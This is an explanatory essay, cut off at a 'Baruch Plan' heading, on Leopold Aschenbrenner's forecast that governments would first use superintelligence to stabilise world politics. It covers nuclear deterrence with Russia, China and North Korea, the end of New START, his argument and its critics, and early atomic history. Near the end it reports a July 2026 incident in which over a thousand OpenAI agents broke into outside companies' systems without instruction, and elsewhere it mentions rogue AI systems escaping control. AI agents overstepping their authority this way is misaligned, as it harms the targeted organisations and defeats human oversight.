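# Using superintelligence to stabilise world politics and stop new weapons of mass destruction

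## What is mutually assured destruction, and does it hold with Russia, China and North Korea?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, that if superintelligence arrived when the international situation was volatile, governments would first use it to stabilise the situation. He said they would somehow have to stop new weapons of mass destruction from spreading and "maintain mutually assured destruction with North Korea, Russia, and China".

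Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the new ones Aschenbrenner had in mind include engineered pathogens and swarms of mosquito-sized drones. Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is an idea from the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government can only maintain what already exists, so the prediction depends partly on whether the United States and each of Russia, China and North Korea could really destroy one another today, whoever struck first.

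Since September 2026 "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning in the US government, because President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to the text in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order defines the new term as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, which would include a good spam filter. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that agencies had followed the order unevenly. An American official who talks about super intelligence in the armed forces may therefore mean ordinary software.

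### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A state can sometimes do this with defences good enough to make the attack fail. No state has had such defences against a large nuclear missile attack, so nuclear states rely on the threat of retaliation. This threat works only if they have second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces and command systems that can survive an attack and retaliate. Two states are in a condition of mutually assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being struck first, whether or not either government wants this or has adopted it as policy.

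How much destruction is enough has always been a matter of judgement. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara put the threshold at roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His figures have no special authority today, but they show that "destruction" originally meant the end of a country as a working society. Losing a city or two would be a catastrophe, but a much smaller one.

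The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the most confident case that mutually assured destruction keeps the peace. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) explains his reasoning that leaders can easily calculate what one country's nuclear weapons could do to another, and that rational leaders who have done so avoid war. Waltz concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero". No two states have ever exchanged nuclear weapons, as his theory predicts, but that could also be luck. It is hard to tell, partly because governments may still be keeping many close calls secret, as Zatsepina points out.

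The obvious way to escape MAD is to destroy the other side's weapons before it can launch them. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces and their command, rather than its cities. If both sides suspect that such an attack might work, a crisis becomes dangerous even when neither wants a war, because each has a reason to strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first.

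All this explains why counting warheads is a poor test of MAD. The retaliation a state can deliver after an attack is roughly

$$R = N \times s \times c \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of warheads it had beforehand, $s$ the share that survives, $c$ the share of survivors that receive a launch order and work, and $d$ the share of those that get past any defences. Take a state with 1,000 warheads at a handful of known airfields, and another with 100, half of them on submarines at sea. A surprise attack could leave the owner of the thousand with almost nothing, while the owner of the hundred would still have about fifty. Finding hidden launchers would lower $s$, cutting communications would lower $c$, and better missile defence would lower $d$. An AI system that did any of these well enough could undo MAD without anyone's arsenal changing size.

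The number of warheads a state puts on each missile also affects the incentive to strike first. Many missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that one such missile could destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. If each of those ten missiles carries three warheads, an attacker whose warheads all hit uses ten to destroy thirty. If each carries only one, the attacker uses ten to destroy ten, and a cautious planner would probably aim two at each silo, using twenty to destroy ten. Missiles with many warheads in fixed silos therefore favour whichever side strikes first. Kristensen and Korda warn that leaders in a crisis could come under pressure to launch early to avoid losing their best weapons.

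### How each kind of force survives

A ballistic-missile submarine survives because the enemy does not know where it is. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all adopted such submarines early, arguing that their relative invulnerability to surprise attack made them stabilising. Only submarines at sea have this protection, since one in port is a large target in a known location. Britain has four and always keeps at least one on patrol. With their replacements late, British crews now reportedly spend 150 to 200 days at sea at a stretch, compared with 60 to 70 in the 1970s. However, Kristensen and Korda observe that a modern submarine close to an enemy's coast can hit targets much faster than a land-based intercontinental missile can, which makes it a good weapon for a first strike as well as for retaliation.

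Mobile launchers are heavy vehicles that carry a missile by road. They survive by leaving their bases and moving around, so they need enough warning to leave. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI is making it possible to track targets that survive by moving or hiding, which include both mobile launchers and submarines.

Anyone with satellite photographs can find missile silos, so their survival depends on reinforced concrete and large numbers. An attacker has to hit each silo almost directly, including the empty ones unless it can tell which they are. A cruder way to avoid losing the missiles is to fire them before the incoming warheads arrive. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they must keep missiles on high alert for this reason. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high-alert ballistic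 missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. As a result, a president may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

Bombers on the ground are the easiest nuclear forces to destroy. They survive by scattering to more airfields or by taking off, and unlike missiles they can turn back. Before 2025, Russia kept about 67 strategic bombers at two bases. Ukrainian drones damaged several of them in 2025, leaving around 60, and satellite images show that Russia spread many of the bombers across three other airfields. The United States plans to increase the number of bases for its nuclear-capable bombers from three to five.

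Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit part of Russia's nuclear force. India also used conventional weapons in May 2025 to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Neither country came close to removing its opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan both took deliberate steps to keep their conflict conventional. But governments can now attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons, which gives them more ways to erode a rival's deterrent and more ways to be misunderstood.

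### Russia

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, keeps a running public count of the world's arsenals. Its page, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, carries these estimates for the start of 2026:

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Of these, deployed strategic warheads | Total including retired warheads |
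|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,670 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| North Korea | about 60 | 0 | about 60 |

Strategic warheads are, loosely, the long-range ones. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases rather than in storage. The US figures rest on numbers its government released as recently as 2024. The figures for Russia, China and North Korea involve much more inference.

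MAD holds with Russia. The two countries have roughly equal numbers of deployed strategic warheads, and each spreads them over submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, so no single technical surprise would disarm either. If an American first strike destroyed nine in ten of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, about 180 would be left, three times North Korea's entire arsenal. Russia would also have about 800 strategic warheads in storage, if the storage sites survived. If the United States lost the same share of its deployed strategic warheads, it would have about 170 left.

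American officials put the Russian total a little higher. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 of them for strategic forces. His strategic figure nearly matches Kristensen and colleagues' combined count of deployed and stored strategic weapons. The disagreement is about shorter-range weapons, which hardly affect MAD, although they matter a great deal for a war in Europe.

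Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era missiles and submarines, but its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years late. Most of the Sarmat's test launches have failed, including one in 2025 that badly damaged the launch site. Russia has also been testing more unusual weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it said flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025 and a nuclear-armed torpedo. Both would bypass a shield built against ballistic missiles, so Russia evidently does not take its second strike for granted. Kristensen and Korda think the most important reason every nuclear state is modernising may be to keep its second strike secure as rivals' weapons and defences improve.

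It is less clear whether Russian leaders draw Waltz's conclusions from MAD. Zatsepina argues that "strategic deterrence" in Russian doctrine is broader than the Western term and means a continuous effort, in peace and war, to shape an opponent's behaviour with military and non-military pressure. She finds a tradition of coercive signalling, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation in that doctrine. On this reading, Russian leaders may regard a nuclear threat as a normal part of deterrence even when American leaders see it as a sign that deterrence is failing. Her evidence is doctrine, speeches and other scholars' work, so it shows how Russian officials describe deterrence but cannot establish what they would do in a crisis. Russia's revised doctrine of November 2024 is consistent with her account, since it appeared to widen the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

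### China

For decades China kept a small nuclear force and stored its warheads apart from its missiles, on the theory that an enemy would be deterred if it could not be certain of destroying the whole force. China is now expanding that force quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and the Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of silos. China also has six ballistic-missile submarines, refitted with a longer-range missile, and US officials have said privately that a submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. It is developing an early-warning system that would let it launch its silo missiles before an attack lands, as Russia and the United States can.

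China's warhead stockpile has grown more slowly than its number of launchers. The estimate rose from about 600 to about 620 during 2025, which is a sixth of the American stockpile. The Pentagon forecast in 2022 that China would have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, which would now require adding nearly 100 a year. The new silos make this possible, but it would be a sharp change of pace. Kristensen and colleagues say the forecast depends on things nobody outside China knows, such as how many warheads each missile will carry and how much fissile material China will produce. For now the missiles in the new silo fields seem to carry one warhead each, which by the arithmetic above makes them less tempting to attack than missiles carrying several.

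Whether China could destroy the United States after being struck first probably depends on how much warning it had. In a surprise attack, China would have perhaps 34 warheads on its launchers and the rest in storage, and the outcome would depend on how many storage sites the attacker had found. After a week of crisis, with warheads fitted and launchers dispersed, China's forces would be far harder to destroy. Even then, if nine in ten warheads were lost, about 60 would remain, some of them for missiles that cannot reach North America. That falls short of McNamara's threshold, but it is difficult to imagine an American president risking such retaliation for any gain. "Mutual vulnerability" describes this relationship better than MAD does, because each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can be confident of preventing it. If China's build-up continues, the relationship will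 become full MAD.

American governments built treaties with Moscow on the understanding that each side could destroy the other, but they have avoided publicly acknowledging the same about China. The usual reasons are that China might then feel safer using conventional force, above all against Taiwan, and that allies such as Japan might doubt whether the United States would risk its own cities for theirs. Critics reply that the United States is vulnerable whether or not it says so, and that refusing to admit it gives China a reason to keep building nuclear weapons until nobody can deny it.

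Recent US policy has not moved towards such an admission. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites President Trump's January 2025 plan for much larger homeland missile defences and an August 2026 speech by the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, about limited nuclear options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". It also describes the United States, Russia and China as three nuclear "peers". That is fair for launchers and ambition, but China is still some years from being a peer in warheads.

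The purpose of the build-up is also uncertain. China is building more silos, more submarines and an early-warning system. A country would build much the same things whether it wanted only to protect its second strike against better American sensors and defences or wanted cover for a war over Taiwan. China's missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, only its third there after one in the 1980s and another in 2024, does not show which purpose it has.

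### North Korea

Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has probably assembled around 60 warheads and has the material for at least 90. It has tested six nuclear devices, one with a yield of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its means of delivering warheads to the United States are less proven. By January 2026, the large Hwasong-19 intercontinental missile had flown once and its successor, the Hwasong-20, had not flown. North Korea says it has tested part of a system for putting several warheads on one missile, but South Korean officials say the test failed.

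North Korea's 60 warheads are enough to threaten terrible damage, but not enough to destroy the United States. Seoul and Tokyo are within easy range, and an American president would have to assume that a warhead or two might reach an American city, even though US homeland missile defences might stop some. But some of the warheads are for regional targets, an American first strike would destroy others, and some would fail or miss. The United States could destroy North Korea many times over, so only North Korea faces assured destruction.

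"Mutually assured destruction with North Korea" is therefore a loose term for deterrence between unequals, which can still work. Kim Jong Un has every reason to expect that using a nuclear weapon would end his rule, and US leaders could not count on finding all 60 warheads in time. But North Korea, as the weaker side, would have a worse problem in a crisis than Russia, because its leaders might conclude that they would lose any weapons they did not fire at once if they believed an attack was coming. North Korea is working on lower-yield warheads and on missiles that can manoeuvre around defences. Kristensen and Korda read this as an effort to widen its options for using nuclear weapons, and some of those options would presumably involve using them early in a conflict.

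The United States cannot avoid being vulnerable to Russia's nuclear weapons, but it might one day be able to avoid being vulnerable to North Korea's, because that force is small enough that better tracking and interceptors could plausibly neutralise it. Stabilising the situation and maintaining mutually assured destruction would then be separate aims, which Aschenbrenner's loosely worded sentence combines.

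### The end of New START

New START, a treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to report what they had. Russia's last declaration, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*, was in September 2022, when it reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. Independent estimates are higher because they include all the weapons stored at bomber bases. The exchange of data stopped in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House names two main obstacles to an extension: the war in Ukraine, and American worry that an arsenal sized against Russia would be too small once China had finished expanding its own.

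New START's expiry did not end MAD, which never depended on a treaty, but it did remove the limit on deployed warheads and the official count of them. Both countries could now deploy more warheads without building any. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that Russia would mainly do this by putting more warheads on each missile as it modernises. The United States, which holds about 1,930 warheads in reserve, could load more onto its existing launchers and bring empty ones back into use. Neither the Biden administration nor the second Trump administration in its first year made such a change, though Kristensen and Korda think it possible now that the limit has gone. By September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) described all three of the largest powers as seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.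 Extra warheads would add little to these countries' ability to destroy one another, but putting more on each silo missile would probably weaken crisis stability by making a first strike more rewarding.

Including China in a successor to New START would make it harder to agree on limits. Equal limits are an obvious compromise between two countries, but if the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, each of them must accept fewer weapons than the United States has, and neither has shown any wish to. Perry World House doubts that the old superpower model of arms control can be adapted at all.

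The wider agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons is under strain too. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members hold a review conference about every five years, and the last three, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without consensus on a final document. The 2026 conference closed in May without agreement even after the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The treaty and its inspections continue regardless, but North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, takes part in neither.

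## Why expect governments to use superintelligence for stability first?

Aschenbrenner made his prediction while arguing with Patel over whether the US government should take charge of superintelligence. Patel had asked what would be left for private companies afterwards. "If we're in a volatile international situation, initial applications will focus on stabilizing it," Aschenbrenner answered, adding that this was not what he wanted to use superintelligence for. He then said that "somehow we need to" stop new weapons and maintain MAD.

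The sentence about initial applications is a conditional forecast. The sentence about weapons and MAD describes what governments would need to do, though they might not try or might fail. Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the reasoning behind both in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay released on the day of the interview.

### The argument in six steps

The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive job about as well as a person.

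1. AI automates AI research. Better algorithms have been making training about three times as efficient every year, which is half an order of magnitude. With the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, Aschenbrenner expects companies to get ten years of these gains in one. That is five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, and he thinks it would take AI from human level to far beyond it.
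2. Superintelligence speeds up other research, beginning with robotics, so that a century of technical progress takes less than ten years.
3. Some of this progress produces new means of mass killing and makes killing cheaper. His examples include pathogens that spread silently before they kill, nuclear weapons that nobody can detect on their way, and mosquito-sized drones carrying poison.
4. Spies steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy has the model, and can use it to develop the same weapons.
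5. The US government takes charge of the leading companies' work in some form and puts national survival ahead of products.
6. Civilian uses follow once the danger has eased, as nuclear power followed the bomb. Boeing, similarly, built bombers for the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner gives the government several jobs in the first period:

- harden infrastructure, the armed forces and government itself against superhuman hacking;
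- restore the balance between attack and defence in biology;
- develop tools to control superintelligence, and shut down rogue systems that escape from other people's careless projects;
- set up a non-proliferation regime and, if necessary, enforce it, so that Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups cannot use superintelligence to build weapons that hold the world hostage.

He told Patel that an attacker could make a thousand different viruses, and that a defender would have to counter each one. The imbalance might last until somebody found a defence against every possible virus, which he thought might happen at some point.

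The essay's list does not include maintaining MAD. The closest it comes is a passage about countermeasures to drone swarms that could destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Those countermeasures would protect only America's ability to retaliate, and MAD requires both sides to have that ability. In the interview, Aschenbrenner also expected that a country two years ahead in superintelligence could find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers and destroy them with drones. Doing this to Russia would end MAD. He may have wanted MAD only as a stopgap until the United States was safely ahead, but he did not say so.

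### Forecast and recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a forecast. He expects the national security agencies to take over AI development, whoever is president, and the first uses of superintelligence to be defensive. He recommends securing the AI companies against spies now, building the largest data centres in the United States or allied democracies, and gaining a lead of perhaps two years. The United States would then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in exchange for restraint.

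The forecast could come true even if governments ignored all of this advice. Aschenbrenner thinks officials will quite likely step in late and clumsily, as they did with COVID, after spies have already stolen the weights. He told Patel he had "very mixed feelings" about a government project, and in the essay he calls the project inevitable but not necessarily good.

Some of the criticism therefore applies only to the recommendations. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argues that government should not control AI, but one can agree and still expect that it will. Thierer also observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control. If so, such calls about AI are weak evidence that government will take control of it.

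*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the forecast can't be separated from the advice, because describing AI as a matter of national survival makes officials treat it as one, which helps to create the dangerous world described. The critique draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with the existential threats of the twentieth century because they saw them as threats to the nation, when they could have seen them as threats to humanity, and so answered with military force and deterrence.

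The Manhattan Project comparison has spread among US officials, though so far they have adopted the project's name much more readily than its structure. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Aschenbrenner's influence on this is hard to determine because officials were worried about China long before he wrote.

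### Would new weapons appear that fast?

The military value of a lead in superintelligence depends heavily on how much it would speed up military research. If it made research ten times faster, a two-year lead would be worth about 20 years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner thinks Western forces had roughly that advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when by his figures they destroyed the enemy at a ratio of 100 to 1. If research went only three times faster, the same lead would be worth about six years, which would worry a rival's generals but probably not let anyone disarm a nuclear power.

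The first step, automated AI research, looks much less speculative than in 2024. In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, after working on it with its Claude model.

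However, a drone swarm, unlike a mathematical proof, needs a factory and a test range. Aschenbrenner accepts that there would be a gap between having superintelligence and having robots to build what it designs. He expects the gap to be brief, because an AI could instruct ordinary factory workers through glasses and earphones until the robots were available. Of all the parts of the argument, this expectation has the least evidence behind it, and success in mathematics does little to support it.

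The nuclear bomb is a large exception to the claim that killing gets cheaper. Eighty years after Hiroshima, no terrorist group has built one, mainly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and governments can control both. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blogger's review of the essay's forecasts, makes this point about control. Aschenbrenner told Patel that nuclear weapons could have gone much worse if physics had allowed "pocket nukes for everybody". So the trend he describes depends on whether a weapon has a scarce ingredient that governments can guard. A weapon that requires mostly knowledge would be much harder to contain, which is why pathogens matter more to his case than drones do.

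He uses North Korea to illustrate this. The US government assesses that North Korea has a national programme to develop biological weapons but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Aschenbrenner guesses that a small number of top scientists holds the programme back, and that superintelligence would remove this limit. That is plausible, but the programme is secret, and it could also be short of equipment or chances to test.

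### Would the technology leak?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that stealing secrets from AI companies was easy. His example was an engineer at Google, probably the best defended of these companies. Prosecutors accused the engineer of copying important AI code into Apple Notes, exporting it as a PDF and taking it to China. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up a national project, judged that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. Having an agent inside a company is not the same as stealing the weights of its best model, but a theft would presumably start that way.

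A thief would also need computers to run the model on. Aschenbrenner calculates that a country with a third as much computing power as the United States could run about 33 million automated scientists when the Americans had 100 million. North Korea would have a tiny fraction of that. Stolen weights would therefore help it much more with a pathogen, which might take only the expertise of a small team, than with an army of drones.

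Others may not need to steal anything. Patel objected that inventors often arrive at the same idea at about the same time, as several did with the light bulb. The Soviet physicists who copied the American bomb had a better design of their own, and copied it only because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, told them to. Dubach adds that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025 after spending a fraction of what the leading American labs were spending. He takes this as evidence that algorithms spread through published papers and reverse engineering.

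Aschenbrenner replied to Patel that even six months or a year would make an enormous difference during an intelligence explosion, his term for the period when AI rapidly improves AI. This is consistent, but it makes the case for secrecy depend on progress being very fast. If progress is only moderately fast, the year gained by locking down the labs doesn't matter very much.

### Would the government take charge?

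*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet private companies make most of these, and the government is just a customer, often not the largest. On this view, nationalisation is expensive, and governments do not need it to keep secrets or stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner would reply that these are the wrong comparisons, since a steel company cannot overthrow the government and a company with superintelligence perhaps could. Private firms make parts for nuclear weapons, but no government lets them own a finished one. The disagreement is about whether superintelligence would contribute to military power, as electricity does, or would itself be a weapon. If officials came to believe it was a weapon, they would be very unlikely to leave it in private hands.

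His version of a takeover is also looser than "Manhattan Project" suggests. It might be a joint venture between the companies and the government, or an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This makes the forecast more believable but harder to check. Dubach counts it as a partial success because Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and Claude became the first AI model authorised on classified networks. But if ordinary defence contracts are enough, the forecast could hardly have failed. A better test is who decides what the most advanced systems work on first. If the government is only a customer, it can put stability first in whatever it buys, but the company still decides how to use the rest of its computers.

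Leicht argued in *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’* that investors have little reason to fund progress towards AGI if it attracts foreign spies and success means that the government takes the results away. Investors funded it anyway. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites reports that Anthropic's plans for its stock market flotation set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. People do not usually pay such prices for companies that they expect the government to seize, so investors evidently thought that a takeover was unlikely or that they would profit from it.

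### Patel's objections

Patel accepted much of the argument about speed but doubted that civilian uses would have to wait. Nuclear power arrived about ten years after the bomb, he said, whereas with AI "all the applications are immediately unlocked". A model that could design a pathogen could presumably design drugs just as soon. He compared superintelligence to gaining 100 million more people like John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked on the bomb and on early computers, and he thought nobody would respond to that by nationalising them all.

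Aschenbrenner replied that people would worry about 100 million von Neumanns as they worry about the rise of China, except that the change would be a hundred times larger and would happen within a few years. This explains why a government would be alarmed, but it does not show that the government would hold back civilian uses. He had already conceded that he expected AI to be widely available even under a government project, with companies releasing models about two years behind the best and the state restricting only the most dangerous uses. This is a weaker claim than "stability first, products later". The government would have priority access to the newest systems while everyone else used slightly older ones, which seems more plausible than holding back all civilian products until the world is stable.

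Patel's other objection was that a state monopoly is dangerous. If the point of beating China is to avoid living under a top-down authoritarian system, he asked, why hand the most important technology in history to a top-down government? He thought companies might at least balance one another. He also thought nationalisation could not be undone, so it would be better to wait for evidence that progress was that fast.

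In reply, Aschenbrenner doubted that enough companies would exist to balance one another. He thought the cost of the largest data centres would leave two or three, all racing, and that if one got six months ahead, its chief executive would hold more power than any private citizen ever had. He preferred to rely on Congress, the courts, the constitution and allied governments, which had all survived earlier upheavals, whereas OpenAI's unusual board structure had collapsed in its first test, in November 2023. He wanted the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, and the AI systems themselves to refuse unconstitutional orders, as generals are supposed to.

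The record of American institutions did not reassure Patel, because they had nearly broken several times and most governments in history had been dictatorships. Gibbons's work gives another reason for doubt. Aschenbrenner's favourite example of institutions controlling a terrible weapon is the nuclear arsenal, but a US president can order a nuclear launch alone, so the checks Aschenbrenner admires are weakest over the decision to launch. Gibbons is just as uneasy about a few chief executives deciding when to release powerful models, so her argument favours spreading the decision among more people, whether they work for a company or for the state.

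Patel pointed out that a government with its own robot factories would not need to trade with its citizens, who would lose the leverage they have now. Neither man had a good answer to this. Aschenbrenner agreed it would be "rough" and said he saw no alternative. By the end Patel was "somewhat on the way there" and was willing to have the government handle security and approve large training runs, as long as several companies kept competing.

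### The timetable so far

Aschenbrenner dated most of his forecasts, and some of those dates have now arrived. An early critic, Kannegieter (2024), argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on shaky assumptions. But Dubach found that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on course. The best AI score rose from about 60% to 94% on a set of graduate-level science questions that Aschenbrenner expected AI to master within a generation or two of models.

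| Forecast in June 2024 | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates | 2025–26 | Happened |
| A sombre mood in Washington, with officials asking whether to start an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | The phrase is common, but the White House is optimistic |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher | 2027 | On course |
| A government project is under way | 2027–28 | No sign of one |
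| Intelligence explosion | 2028–29 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |

The political predictions have fared worse. Dubach found no merger of the labs, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. The US government relaxed its controls on chip exports, including to China, and approved the sale of advanced chips for the kind of Gulf data centres Aschenbrenner had warned against. In November 2025 President Trump did launch the Genesis Mission, which uses government laboratories for AI-assisted science, and he invoked the Manhattan Project when he announced it. According to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, AI developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission, about a quarter of one per cent of a trillion dollars.

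Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change minds, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into outside companies' systems without a person telling them to. Over 1,300 employees of leading labs then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower gains in capability.

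The government did not take over. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise to monitor their models, check their own controls, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. In Basu's summary, the companies should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

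Aschenbrenner could fairly say that his deadline for a government project has not passed, and that Washington moved slowly on the atomic bomb too. Officials also have more coercive powers than the accord suggests. During a contract dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. But the July incident is evidence against the forecast, because it was the sort of shock that was supposed to make the government step in.

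It also prompted demands that Aschenbrenner had not given much weight. Townhall's column cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and in November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban. Others do want a government takeover, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Like Aschenbrenner, he compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction, but he worries about oligarchs rather than China. A frightened government could choose any of these courses. If it keeps choosing self-regulation and the technical forecasts prove right, superintelligence will arrive while private companies still decide how to use it.

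## What did governments do first with nuclear weapons, and with today's AI?

Aschenbrenner bases his expectation partly on the history of the atomic bomb. When scientists first unlocked nuclear energy, he told Patel, "you had to stabilize the situation". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, so those four years are the closest thing to a test of his idea. A second, shorter and messier record begins in 2024, when governments started using frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

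### Hiroshima and the Quebec Agreement

The United States first used nuclear weapons to fight a war. It bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, less than a month after its first test, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. If ending a war counted as stabilisation, almost any military use would count too, and the forecast could not be wrong.

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the Hiroshima bomb of 1945 was much like the firebombing already destroying Japanese cities, and that the real change came with hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles. This is a defensible view of the damage, but it weakens his analogy. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to defeat or disarm the others with losses it would accept. If the early bombs did not provide one, American behaviour in the 1940s is limited evidence of how a state with such an advantage would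 behave.

Churchill and Roosevelt made the earliest agreement to control the atomic bomb at Quebec in August 1943, two years before the first one was built. They secretly agreed to pool their work, never to use the weapon against each other, and to use it against others only if both consented. In July 1945, Britain consented to its use against Japan. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* takes this pact as a model. Its chapter on a government takeover of AI development, *The Project*, suggests that the United States build superintelligence with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies on similar terms.

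The original pact did not last. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of it, passed an Atomic Energy Act that stopped the government sharing nuclear secrets with any other country, including Britain, an ally that had helped to build the first bomb. Because the United States had shut it out, Britain started its own weapons programme in 1947 and became the third nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 1952.

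### Groves and the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons by denying them uranium. Patel recounted that Groves planned to acquire the rights to every uranium deposit in the world, which seemed feasible because nobody realised how much uranium there was. The United States and Britain set up a joint trust in 1944 to make the purchases. The mine they most wanted was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, where the ore was typically 65% uranium. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, notes that officials removed the mine from maps. After the war, the United States kept control of the mine to deny the ore to the Soviet Union.

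The Soviet Union found uranium anyway, in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and its own territory. By the 1950s it was clear that uranium was too abundant for anyone to control all the mines.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. During the war, Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb, because he was counting on scarce ore and backward Soviet industry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who supervised American war research, advised in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They assumed that any country with good scientists could work out the same physics.

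Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of about two years in superintelligence, half as long as the American monopoly on the bomb. He would argue that two years would matter more with superintelligence, because it would speed up the invention of other weapons, which a bomb cannot do. The monopoly is therefore a poor guide to how much a lead in superintelligence would matter, but it shows that whoever is ahead can badly misjudge how long the lead will last.

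### The Baruch Plan

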